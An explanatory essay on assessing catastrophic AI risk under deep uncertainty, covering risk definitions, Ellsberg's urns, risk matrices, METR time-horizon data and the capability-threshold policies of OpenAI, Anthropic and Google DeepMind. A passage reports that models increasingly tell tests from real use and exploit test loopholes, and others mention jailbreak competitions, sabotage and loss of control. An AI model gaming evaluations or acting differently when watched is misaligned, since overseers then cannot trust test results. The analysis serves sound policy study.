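# Analysing catastrophic AI risk under deep uncertainty

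## What is deep uncertainty, and how does it differ from ordinary risk?

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Analysts use the term for long-range problems such as water supply, energy and coastal protection. It also fits many decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

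Car crashes are a familiar example of ordinary risk. A motor insurer cannot say which of its customers will crash next year, but it has records of many drivers, it knows what a crash costs, and nobody disputes that crashes are bad. Engineers, insurers and regulators often assume conditions like these when they manage danger. The catastrophes that people fear from frontier AI, such as its use to build a biological weapon or the loss of human control over autonomous systems, meet few of these conditions.

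### Risk as three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk by the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The risk is the full set of answers, R = {(s, p, x)}, where each triplet gives a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. Writers on AI safety have since adopted this definition. The paper also distinguishes risk from hazard, which is only the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, for example, and crossing it in a rowboat is a much greater risk than crossing it in a liner.

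Suppose a bank lets an AI system make payments on its own. The figures below are invented, and the scenarios exclude one another.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Loss | Probability × loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system pays a batch of invoices twice | 0.1 | $1 million | $100,000 | 0.1101 |
| A fraudster tricks it into a large transfer | 0.01 | $10 million | $100,000 | 0.0101 |
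| A fault spreads to other banks and halts payments | 0.0001 | $1 billion | $100,000 | 0.0001 |

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, lists probability times consequence as a common definition of risk. By that measure, the three scenarios are equal. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, because a rare disaster differs from a frequent nuisance even when the products match. They preferred to plot the last column against the size of the loss, and called the result a risk curve. Where the probabilities are themselves in doubt, they used a family of curves, each marked with a degree of confidence.

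The definition has a weakness that critics had already found in the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents. Endless things can go wrong but any written list is finite, so the danger may lie in a scenario the analysts missed. Kaplan and Garrick replied that every alternative to building reactors has the same defect. They also proposed adding an "other" category to the list, with its own probability.

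### Counted risks and Knight's uncertainty

In the easiest cases, all the answers come from records. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) gave the example of champagne makers, who can treat burst bottles as a fixed cost, like labour or glass, because a nearly constant proportion bursts every year. Fire insurance also turns uncertain losses into a fixed cost, by pooling many building owners. Knight contrasted these statistical probabilities with those of a perfect die, which anyone can calculate without throwing it.

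AI-assisted fraud is close to an ordinary risk, like the champagne bottles, because past cases can be counted. A bank that logs each case in which a criminal uses AI to imitate a customer's voice can calculate the number of cases per 100,000 accounts and the average loss, and set money aside. These figures are reliable only to the extent that the cases are alike, a condition Knight stressed when discussing buildings, and a new voice tool can make last year's cases a poor guide to this year's.

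Knight kept the word "risk" for measurable cases of this sort and used "uncertainty" for those that nobody can measure, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group of similar ones. Under what is now called Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible events but cannot justify probabilities for them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with medicine. When a new drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage is and how harmful it is, and trials show how often the drug causes it. People have imagined a biological weapon made with AI help but have not observed one, and experiments can inform a judgement about it without producing a rate. In a 2024 RAND exercise that the paper discusses, teams playing terrorists planned attacks, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. That finding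 applies to the models and teams in the exercise. It does not give the yearly chance of an attack, and it is little guide to what a later model would add.

### Ellsberg's urns

The distinction between ordinary risk and deep uncertainty can affect what people choose, even though they will bet without statistics when they have to. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes deliberate choices that no set of probabilities can explain.

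An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black and yellow in a proportion the chooser does not know. Someone will draw one ball at random. The chooser first picks between bets I and II, and then between III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
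| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

People very commonly prefer I to II and IV to III. If the chooser gives red, black and yellow the probabilities r, b and y, then preferring I to II implies that r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III implies that b + y is greater than r + y, and so that b is greater than r. No probabilities can satisfy both conditions. The choices also break the "sure-thing principle", one of the statistician L. J. Savage's rules of consistent choice. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same when yellow comes up, the size of that payment should not affect which bet one prefers.

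People prefer bets I and IV because they know the odds. Ellsberg said the other bets involve ambiguity, which depends on how much information one has, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. His evidence was informal, since he put hypothetical choices to people, many of them fellow theorists, but a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman had similar results. Some respondents, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the rules, while others, including Savage himself, broke them and still wanted to after thinking it over. These responses give good reason to think that sensible people treat a known chance and a guessed one differently, but they don't show whether people should.

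The urn also illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. If someone tips it out and counts 20 black balls and 40 yellow ones, we know its contents, but the colour of the next ball drawn is still a matter of chance. Analysts call the first kind, which study can reduce, epistemic uncertainty, and the second, which it cannot, aleatory uncertainty. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic. There is little historical record, outside researchers often cannot inspect the models, and even developers do not fully understand the systems' internal logic, because they fit them to data instead of designing them part by part. Research could in principle remove much of this uncertainty, but Touzet and colleagues expect it to persist for as long as developers build AI in the present way,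 so policymakers and developers may have to make decisions long before the research is done.

### When models and values are in dispute

Ellsberg's chooser knows which colours can be drawn, how the draw works and that $100 is better than nothing, and everyone would agree on these points. Under deep uncertainty, that kind of knowledge or agreement is missing. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), from RAND, the American research organisation that developed much of the field, applies the term where stakeholders do not know or do not agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. The fuller definition associated with Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND also covers disagreement about how to value the outcomes.

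Disagreement matters as much as ignorance in deep uncertainty. Even if each party is confident, the uncertainty is deep when their views conflict and nobody has the evidence to settle the matter. For example, people may disagree about whether a developer should publish the weights of a very capable model, which are the numbers needed to run and alter it. One side may think publication mostly helps defenders, who can study the model and fix the problems they find, while another may think it mostly helps attackers, who can remove the safeguards. Because they disagree about how publication leads to harm, a better estimate of one number in either account would not reconcile them. Even if they agreed about every fact, they might still disagree about how much a small chance of mass death should weigh against open research and less concentrated power.

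### Harms that nobody has described

Nobody can assign a probability to a harm that nobody has imagined, whereas parties to a deep dispute can usually say what they disagree about. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which people cannot conceive of all the relevant events, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that it applies to frontier AI. Their reason is partly mathematical. A probability measure requires events that somebody can specify, so if the list is incomplete, there is no definite set of events over which to spread the probability. Knight had already included such events in his account of uncertainty, almost as an afterthought, describing occurrences so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

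Nobody can give a current example of an unimagined harm, since describing a harm requires imagining it. Analysts can only say where such harms might come from. Before releasing a general-purpose system, developers cannot foresee every way people will use it, or every effect of very many people using it at once. Carpenter and colleagues open with the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not merely the automobile. The AI equivalent of the traffic jam would be an unimagined harm. How analysts can come to imagine such harms is a separate problem.

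The level of uncertainty about a harm can change. Voice fraud was once speculative, but banks can now record cases of it. A large change in the technology can also make a well-counted harm more uncertain again.

### What each level does to risk management

Organisations that manage risk generally work in a cycle. They identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and severe each risk is, evaluate the results against criteria set beforehand, and mitigate any risk that doesn't meet them, by adding safeguards or giving up the activity. Then they monitor the outcome and begin again. In one arrangement that Touzet and colleagues outline for AI, developers estimate the risks and regulators compare the estimates with risk tolerance thresholds fixed in advance.

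The risk management cycle of identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation works as intended when probabilities can be estimated by counting past events. Knightian uncertainty undermines the analysis step. An AI-assisted weapon can be identified as a risk, but a regulator whose limit is one chance in 100,000 a year has no defensible estimate to compare with that limit. Deep uncertainty undermines both analysis, because there are rival causal accounts, and evaluation, because the parties dispute the criteria. It also hampers mitigation when they cannot agree that a safeguard works. Unimagined events are missed at identification, so no later step addresses them specifically, and only general precautions, such as the ability to withdraw a system quickly, offer any protection.

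### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians would reject the idea of a missing probability. In the Bayesian view, a probability measures a person's degree of belief and needs no record of repeated events. Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s measuring the strength of a belief by the bets it would lead someone to make, so a belief of strength 1/3 corresponds to betting at two to one. Savage later proved that anyone whose choices obey his axioms acts as though they had such probabilities, which would turn all of Knight's uncertainty back into risk. Kaplan and Garrick similarly held that a person who is short of data has no alternative to using probability, even for the "other" line on the list. They counted the absence of such accidents so far as evidence, to be weighed using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence.

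The objection is right that one can always produce a number, but one can do so without having grounds for it. Ellsberg observed that someone who has used all the available information to reach an estimate can still ask how much to trust it.

Another of his experiments shows the difference. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A Bayesian who thinks every mixture equally likely gives red a probability of 0.5 in both. If one ball is drawn from each urn, both are red, and both are put back, the probability of red stays at 0.5 for the first urn but rises to 0.67 for the second. The second probability changes because it was based on almost no information, whereas the first was based on a known count. Bayesians can record this difference, as Kaplan and Garrick's families of curves do, but it is lost when an analyst reports a single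 figure.

The estimate for the "other" line can depend heavily on the starting belief. Suppose that serious accidents of unlisted kinds happen on average either once in 10 years or once in 1,000 years, and that 10 years pass without one. An analyst who began by giving the two rates equal odds now expects about 0.028 accidents a year. An analyst who began by giving the higher rate only a 5 per cent chance expects about 0.003. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same evidence, yet their answers differ almost tenfold. Kaplan and Garrick held that rational people with identical information must reach identical probabilities, but that requires an agreed rule for choosing the starting belief, and no such rule exists for harms that nobody has described.

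## Why do established risk frameworks fail on fast-moving AI?

Today's risk management standards were mostly written for other technologies or for AI systems built for a single job. Frontier AI breaks some of the conditions those standards rely on and strains the others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of the risk management cycle and lists just under 40 unsolved problems. It attributes each problem to one of three causes: a lack of scientific consensus, a misfit between frontier AI and the established frameworks, or organisations' failure to carry out what experts already agree on. Nearly half the problems come from misfit, so organisations could follow the existing standards more diligently and still not solve them.

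### What the frameworks ask for

ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a standard for managing any risk an organisation faces. It defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. Organisations set the scope and criteria, then follow the usual risk management cycle, consulting others throughout. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies the same process to AI. Its users consider everyone with a stake in a system, from suppliers to society at large. They look for possible failures in incident reports on similar systems and allow for the possibility that safeguards will fail.

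The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published in 2023, is voluntary. Organisations that use it write down why they are developing a system, what it must do, who has a stake in it and where it will run. They identify the system's possible effects on individuals, communities and society, and revisit these answers as they learn more. NIST describes the framework as a "living document" and in 2024 added a profile for generative AI.

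Under all three, each organisation decides how much risk to accept. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues also found little guidance on where to draw the boundary of a system made from many suppliers' parts, which effects to assess, or how to keep outside reviewers independent. A general standard can reasonably leave such matters to each industry's regulators, but nobody has yet settled them for frontier AI as aviation regulators have for aircraft.

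Even with an agreed limit, an analyst still has to show that a system meets it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power can attempt this because six conditions hold reasonably well in their industries. The table matches each condition with a problem that Ziosi and colleagues list for frontier AI.

| Condition | Unsolved problem for frontier AI | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded system with an intended use | Where to draw the boundary around a model that others modify and reuse | Misfit |
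| A list of failure events | How to identify events that have no precedent | Misfit |
| Frequency data | How to model risks that have little history | No consensus |
| Safeguards with a track record | How to judge whether new safeguards work | No consensus |
| Parts whose interactions are understood | How to account for complex and non-linear interactions | Misfit |
| A system that changes more slowly than its assessment | How to keep tests valid as models improve | No consensus |

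### Systems without clear edges

A risk limit per flight-hour makes sense because an aircraft is a known machine doing a known job. The same language model may tutor a child and help someone write malware, and an hour of one use is not comparable with an hour of the other.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, each organisation works out whether it produces, provides or uses AI. But these roles can overlap. Microsoft and Google each produce and provide AI, and a customer who fine-tunes a model, by training it further on new data, becomes something like a producer too. There is no standard way to list everything a system depends on, or to establish who is responsible for each connection between its components, so everyone's assessment can miss faults at those connections.

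The frameworks cover misuse that an organisation could reasonably foresee, as well as intended use. Methods for foreseeing misuse are immature, because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations also do not work through the possible misuses systematically. Ziosi and colleagues class this as poor implementation, which gives some reason for hope, because security specialists in other industries already know how to plan from an attacker's point of view.

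### Missing events and missing frequencies

Engineers use hazard and operability studies to find out what can go wrong in a chemical plant. They take each part of the process and apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to its properties. For a pipe, this gives no flow, more flow and less flow, and the team looks for the causes and effects of each. The method works because the designers know what the flow should be. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of properties with correct values, and Ziosi and colleagues judge that methods of this kind work less well on such a model. Lists of known AI risks help, but a long list can look complete when it isn't.

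Incident records are a poor substitute for frequency data. The AI Incident Database and similar collections depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may reflect what caught the public's attention instead of what happens most often or does most harm. Estimating how often a model causes a given harm also requires knowing how often people use it and for what, and developers publish little of this information. The hacking incidents of 2026 involving autonomous AI agents show that such events are possible, but not how likely the next one is. For a catastrophe such as loss of control, there are no past cases to count.

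### Risk matrices and Cox's critique

When organisations lack figures, they often use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An analyst places each risk in a cell, and the cell determines its priority. The code of practice for general-purpose AI that accompanies the EU's AI Act lets developers state their estimates this way, and an entry can be as brief as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact.

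In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth. To see why, suppose the lowest band of likelihood is "below 1 in 1,000" a year and the next runs up to 1 in 100, while a "moderate" loss is anything from $1 million to $100 million.

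| Risk | Probability per year | Loss | Cell | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,100 | $90 million | Low likelihood, moderate loss | about $81,800 |
| B | 1 in 1,000,000 | $90 million | Low likelihood, moderate loss | $90 |
| C | 1 in 900 | $2 million | Medium likelihood, moderate loss | about $2,200 |

A and B share a cell although A is about 900 times as likely. Cox called this fault range compression. C ranks above A because C falls just over the line between two bands, although A's expected loss is about 37 times C's. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which an American military standard reverses the ranking of two environmental hazards in the same way.

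Range compression is worst in bands with no outer limit, and AI catastrophes fall in them on both scales. If the top band of severity is "more than 1,000 deaths", an accident that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 2 billion receive the same rating.

Cox advised people to use risk matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Talbot agrees, but objects that the scales in Cox's own paper are poorly defined. Better scales help. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, uses five bands of likelihood, each covering a range five times as great as the one before. However, an analyst must still choose one band. Well-informed people could defend several for a pandemic started with AI assistance, and marking a single cell in the matrix hides their disagreement.

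### Safeguards with no track record

Engineers know from long experience how often a pressure valve sticks, but many AI safeguards are only a few years old, and some have no record of use in real conditions. The available evidence is discouraging. In one public competition, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on commercial models from seven companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. These attacks show that weaknesses persist, but estimating an attacker's chance of success would also require the number of failed attempts.

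Safety engineers generally prefer to design a hazard out of a product, because guards can break and people ignore warnings. The nearest equivalent for AI is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. According to Ziosi and colleagues, early evidence suggests that this may work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can also try to remove a capability after training, which is called machine unlearning. This suppresses the capability in most situations, but attackers can often recover it with clever prompts or further training.

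Unlike valves, AI models increasingly behave differently when they are being inspected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A good test result may therefore overstate how safe a model will be after release.

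### The argument from complexity

Analysts often study a machine's parts separately and then combine the results. Complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts, gives reasons to doubt that this will work for AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) starts from Herbert Simon's definition of a complex system as one whose behaviour is not trivial to infer, even from full knowledge of its parts and the laws of their interaction. Large language models already show something like this. Developers can forecast how a model's average error in training will fall as they add data and computing power, but cannot reliably forecast which abilities it will gain.

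Feedback makes prediction harder. An algorithm that estimates house prices can influence what buyers pay, which then shapes its later estimates. Similarly, text written by AI models enters the training data of later models, so errors may compound from one generation to the next. Failures can also cascade between systems, as when a power cut brings down the internet and the loss of the internet causes further power cuts.

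Shared components make failures coincide. Suppose ten banks each use a fraud filter with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the filters fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 100 billion billion. If all ten run on the same AI model and fail only when that model does, the chance is 1 in 100. An analyst who inspected each bank separately could not tell the two cases apart.

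Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies respond to rules by redesigning products to avoid the high-risk category or by passing the risk to customers, so harm moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. Paz concludes that better risk models cannot solve the problem, because risk comes from the interactions of a whole system and is not a property of any one product. The paper makes this argument in general terms and does not test it on a particular law or industry.

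One reply is that people already model other complex systems, such as nuclear plants and financial markets. Nuclear engineers use fault trees to trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees to trace an initial fault forward to its possible outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues describe early attempts to adapt these methods to AI, including one that adds steps for how harm can spread and grow. Paz also recommends causal models and simulations, so even this strong version of the argument is an objection to fixed lists and categories, and still allows modelling.

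Complexity alone does not rule out analysis, but comparing AI with nuclear power makes AI seem easier to analyse than it is. Engineers designed a reactor's parts for known purposes and can test many of them separately. Markets are a closer match because traders adapt to rules and to one another, and market models have not put an end to surprise crashes. A causal model of AI risk can show which steps matter and where a safeguard might interrupt them. Its estimates are least trustworthy for the rarest and largest disasters, where unmodelled connections matter most.

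### A target that moves during the assessment

An assessment is useful only while it describes the system people are using, which for frontier AI may be a matter of months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

The best-known measure of this growth comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long people take to do the task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recorded these METR figures on 6 October 2026, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

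| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The central estimate at 50 per cent success more than doubled in three months, but the intervals overlap, and the upper end of the last one is eleven times its lower end. One reason that interval is so wide is a shortage of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model some time after release or not at all. When it introduced a larger set of tasks in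 January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

Outside analysts have more confidence in the trend in METR's time horizons than in the horizon values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post from late November, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the horizon by the same amount does not always represent the same progress. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from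 30 minutes to 5 hours.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues judge that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original time horizon measure had doubled every four months, and that METR has now added longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress continues where a computer can check the answer, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

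AI progress may be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of capability tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out METR's serious caveats. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR's wider range for the true figure is 1.3 to 3.

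Such estimates can date quickly. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that one prominent researcher had expected no more than 1.3 times this year. Assessment also takes time. METR began its review on 12 August, 85 days before publication. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 60 per cent over that period.

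In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the picture of rapid growth. He compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the trend implies. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success also grew far more slowly than forecasters had projected. He argues that the tests favour tidy tasks with clear answers, a weakness METR acknowledges. His evidence is a good reason to distrust extrapolations of the trend to tasks lasting months or years. It should reassure regulators less about dangerous uses made up of checkable steps, such as finding a flaw in software, because test results may be a better guide to those.

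### The evidence dilemma

The risk management cycle works best when evidence arrives before the decision that depends on it. The abilities of general-purpose AI grow quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. If a government acts early, it may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. For example, if a regulator had fixed a compulsory test for chatbots in 2023, developers might now have to pass a test of written answers when the greater danger comes from agents that act on their own.

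Developers face the same choice. In 2025, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The companies had no proof of danger either, and they released the models with extra safeguards. More evidence about today's models would not settle what to do about later ones, since Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

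Governments are trying to obtain evidence sooner. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI website, counts 11 jurisdictions that have followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. It also describes a June 2026 American executive order that created a voluntary scheme for government testing of frontier models, and a NIST project to write standards faster. But the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, warns that AI capabilities and use are growing faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks. Faster testing can provide some kinds of evidence sooner, but many harms appear only after other companies have built a model into their products and large numbers of people are using them.

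## What do AI developers and regulators use in place of a risk estimate?

Developers who cannot estimate how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe can still test what it can do and say beforehand how they will respond to the results. Their policies use capability thresholds, levels of ability that oblige a developer to add safeguards or stop. Anthropic calls the promises attached to these thresholds "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can help people make biological weapons, then the company must protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have also built on these policies.

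### From a test to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of creating a threat without human help once connected to the right equipment.

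OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon and include questions about fixing laboratory problems. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores and either decides whether the model has reached the threshold or asks for slower evidence, such as laboratory studies and probing by outside experts.

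If the model has reached High, OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each with a safeguard and measure how well the safeguards work. They might train the model to refuse, monitor accounts for misuse or admit only vetted users. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release.

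OpenAI can complete all these steps without stating a probability. It judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, whereas aviation engineers work to a numerical limit. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

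### When the tests are inconclusive

Thresholds work best when tests show clearly whether a model has crossed them. When it rewrote its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

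Instead of estimating the risk, developers have asked whether they can rule the danger out. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated its biological capability as High. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it called the decision precautionary. Other companies that released models with extra safeguards that year reasoned the same way.

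This rule shifts the burden of proof. After an inconclusive test, a developer who must rule out danger will add safeguards, while one who adds them only when danger is proven will release the model without them. Suppose, using invented figures, that one new model in ten could help a novice make a weapon. A quick test flags 95 per cent of these dangerous models but also 60 per cent of harmless ones, because its questions are too easy. A flagged model then has about a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one about 1.4 per cent. A developer who acts only when danger is more likely than not would add no safeguards, whatever the test result. A developer who wants the chance below 5 per cent would add safeguards to every flagged model. Out of 1,000 models, that would cover 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also restrict 540 harmless ones.

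Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supplies the 5 per cent figure in this example, but some such figure is unavoidable because no test can rule anything out completely. If 30 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and all of them fail, a true success rate of 9.5 per cent would still produce that result one time in twenty. Ruling out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 novices. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a cautious rule only if the developer requires strong evidence before declaring a danger ruled out.

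Anthropic faced the same difficulty with its threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

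### GPT-6 Astra and the cost of stopping

Precaution is a fairly small burden when a developer only has to add safeguards it already has, but a much larger one when it has to stop work. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI faced this rule in August 2026. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, met this definition. OpenAI tightened its security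 controls, paused internal activities that did not yet meet them, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and flag risky actions for interruption, but it did not stop all work on the model. The post lists the controls but gives no standard that outsiders could use to check them.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, the company paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get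 the full cyber abilities.

The "cannot rule out" rule brought OpenAI's precautions forward by more than three weeks, which is an advantage over waiting for proof. However, the 2025 framework describes a halt, while OpenAI partially paused work and then made a restricted release. That response may have been reasonable, but the threshold did not determine it. OpenAI had to decide under commercial pressure which work could continue.

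### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic had already changed its policy because of the drawbacks of stopping. It used to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped this language. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund report a second reason, that a company has an incentive not to admit it has reached a threshold that triggers very costly measures.

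Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. The promise to delay does not apply in a close race where some competitor lacks strong safety measures, though Anthropic says it may still choose to pause.

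Google DeepMind's equivalent document is its Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares its September 2025 version with the policies of the other two companies.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threats | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
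| Thresholds | A separate description for each threat | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alerts |
| Response | Existing protections for weapons risks, with stronger measures as goals | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A safety case review before release |
| If competitors are less careful | May proceed, with its reasons in a public report | May lower its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the competitor | May make its own adoption depend on theirs |

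All three companies therefore allow themselves to do less if other developers do less. OpenAI sets the most specific conditions. To lower its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change.

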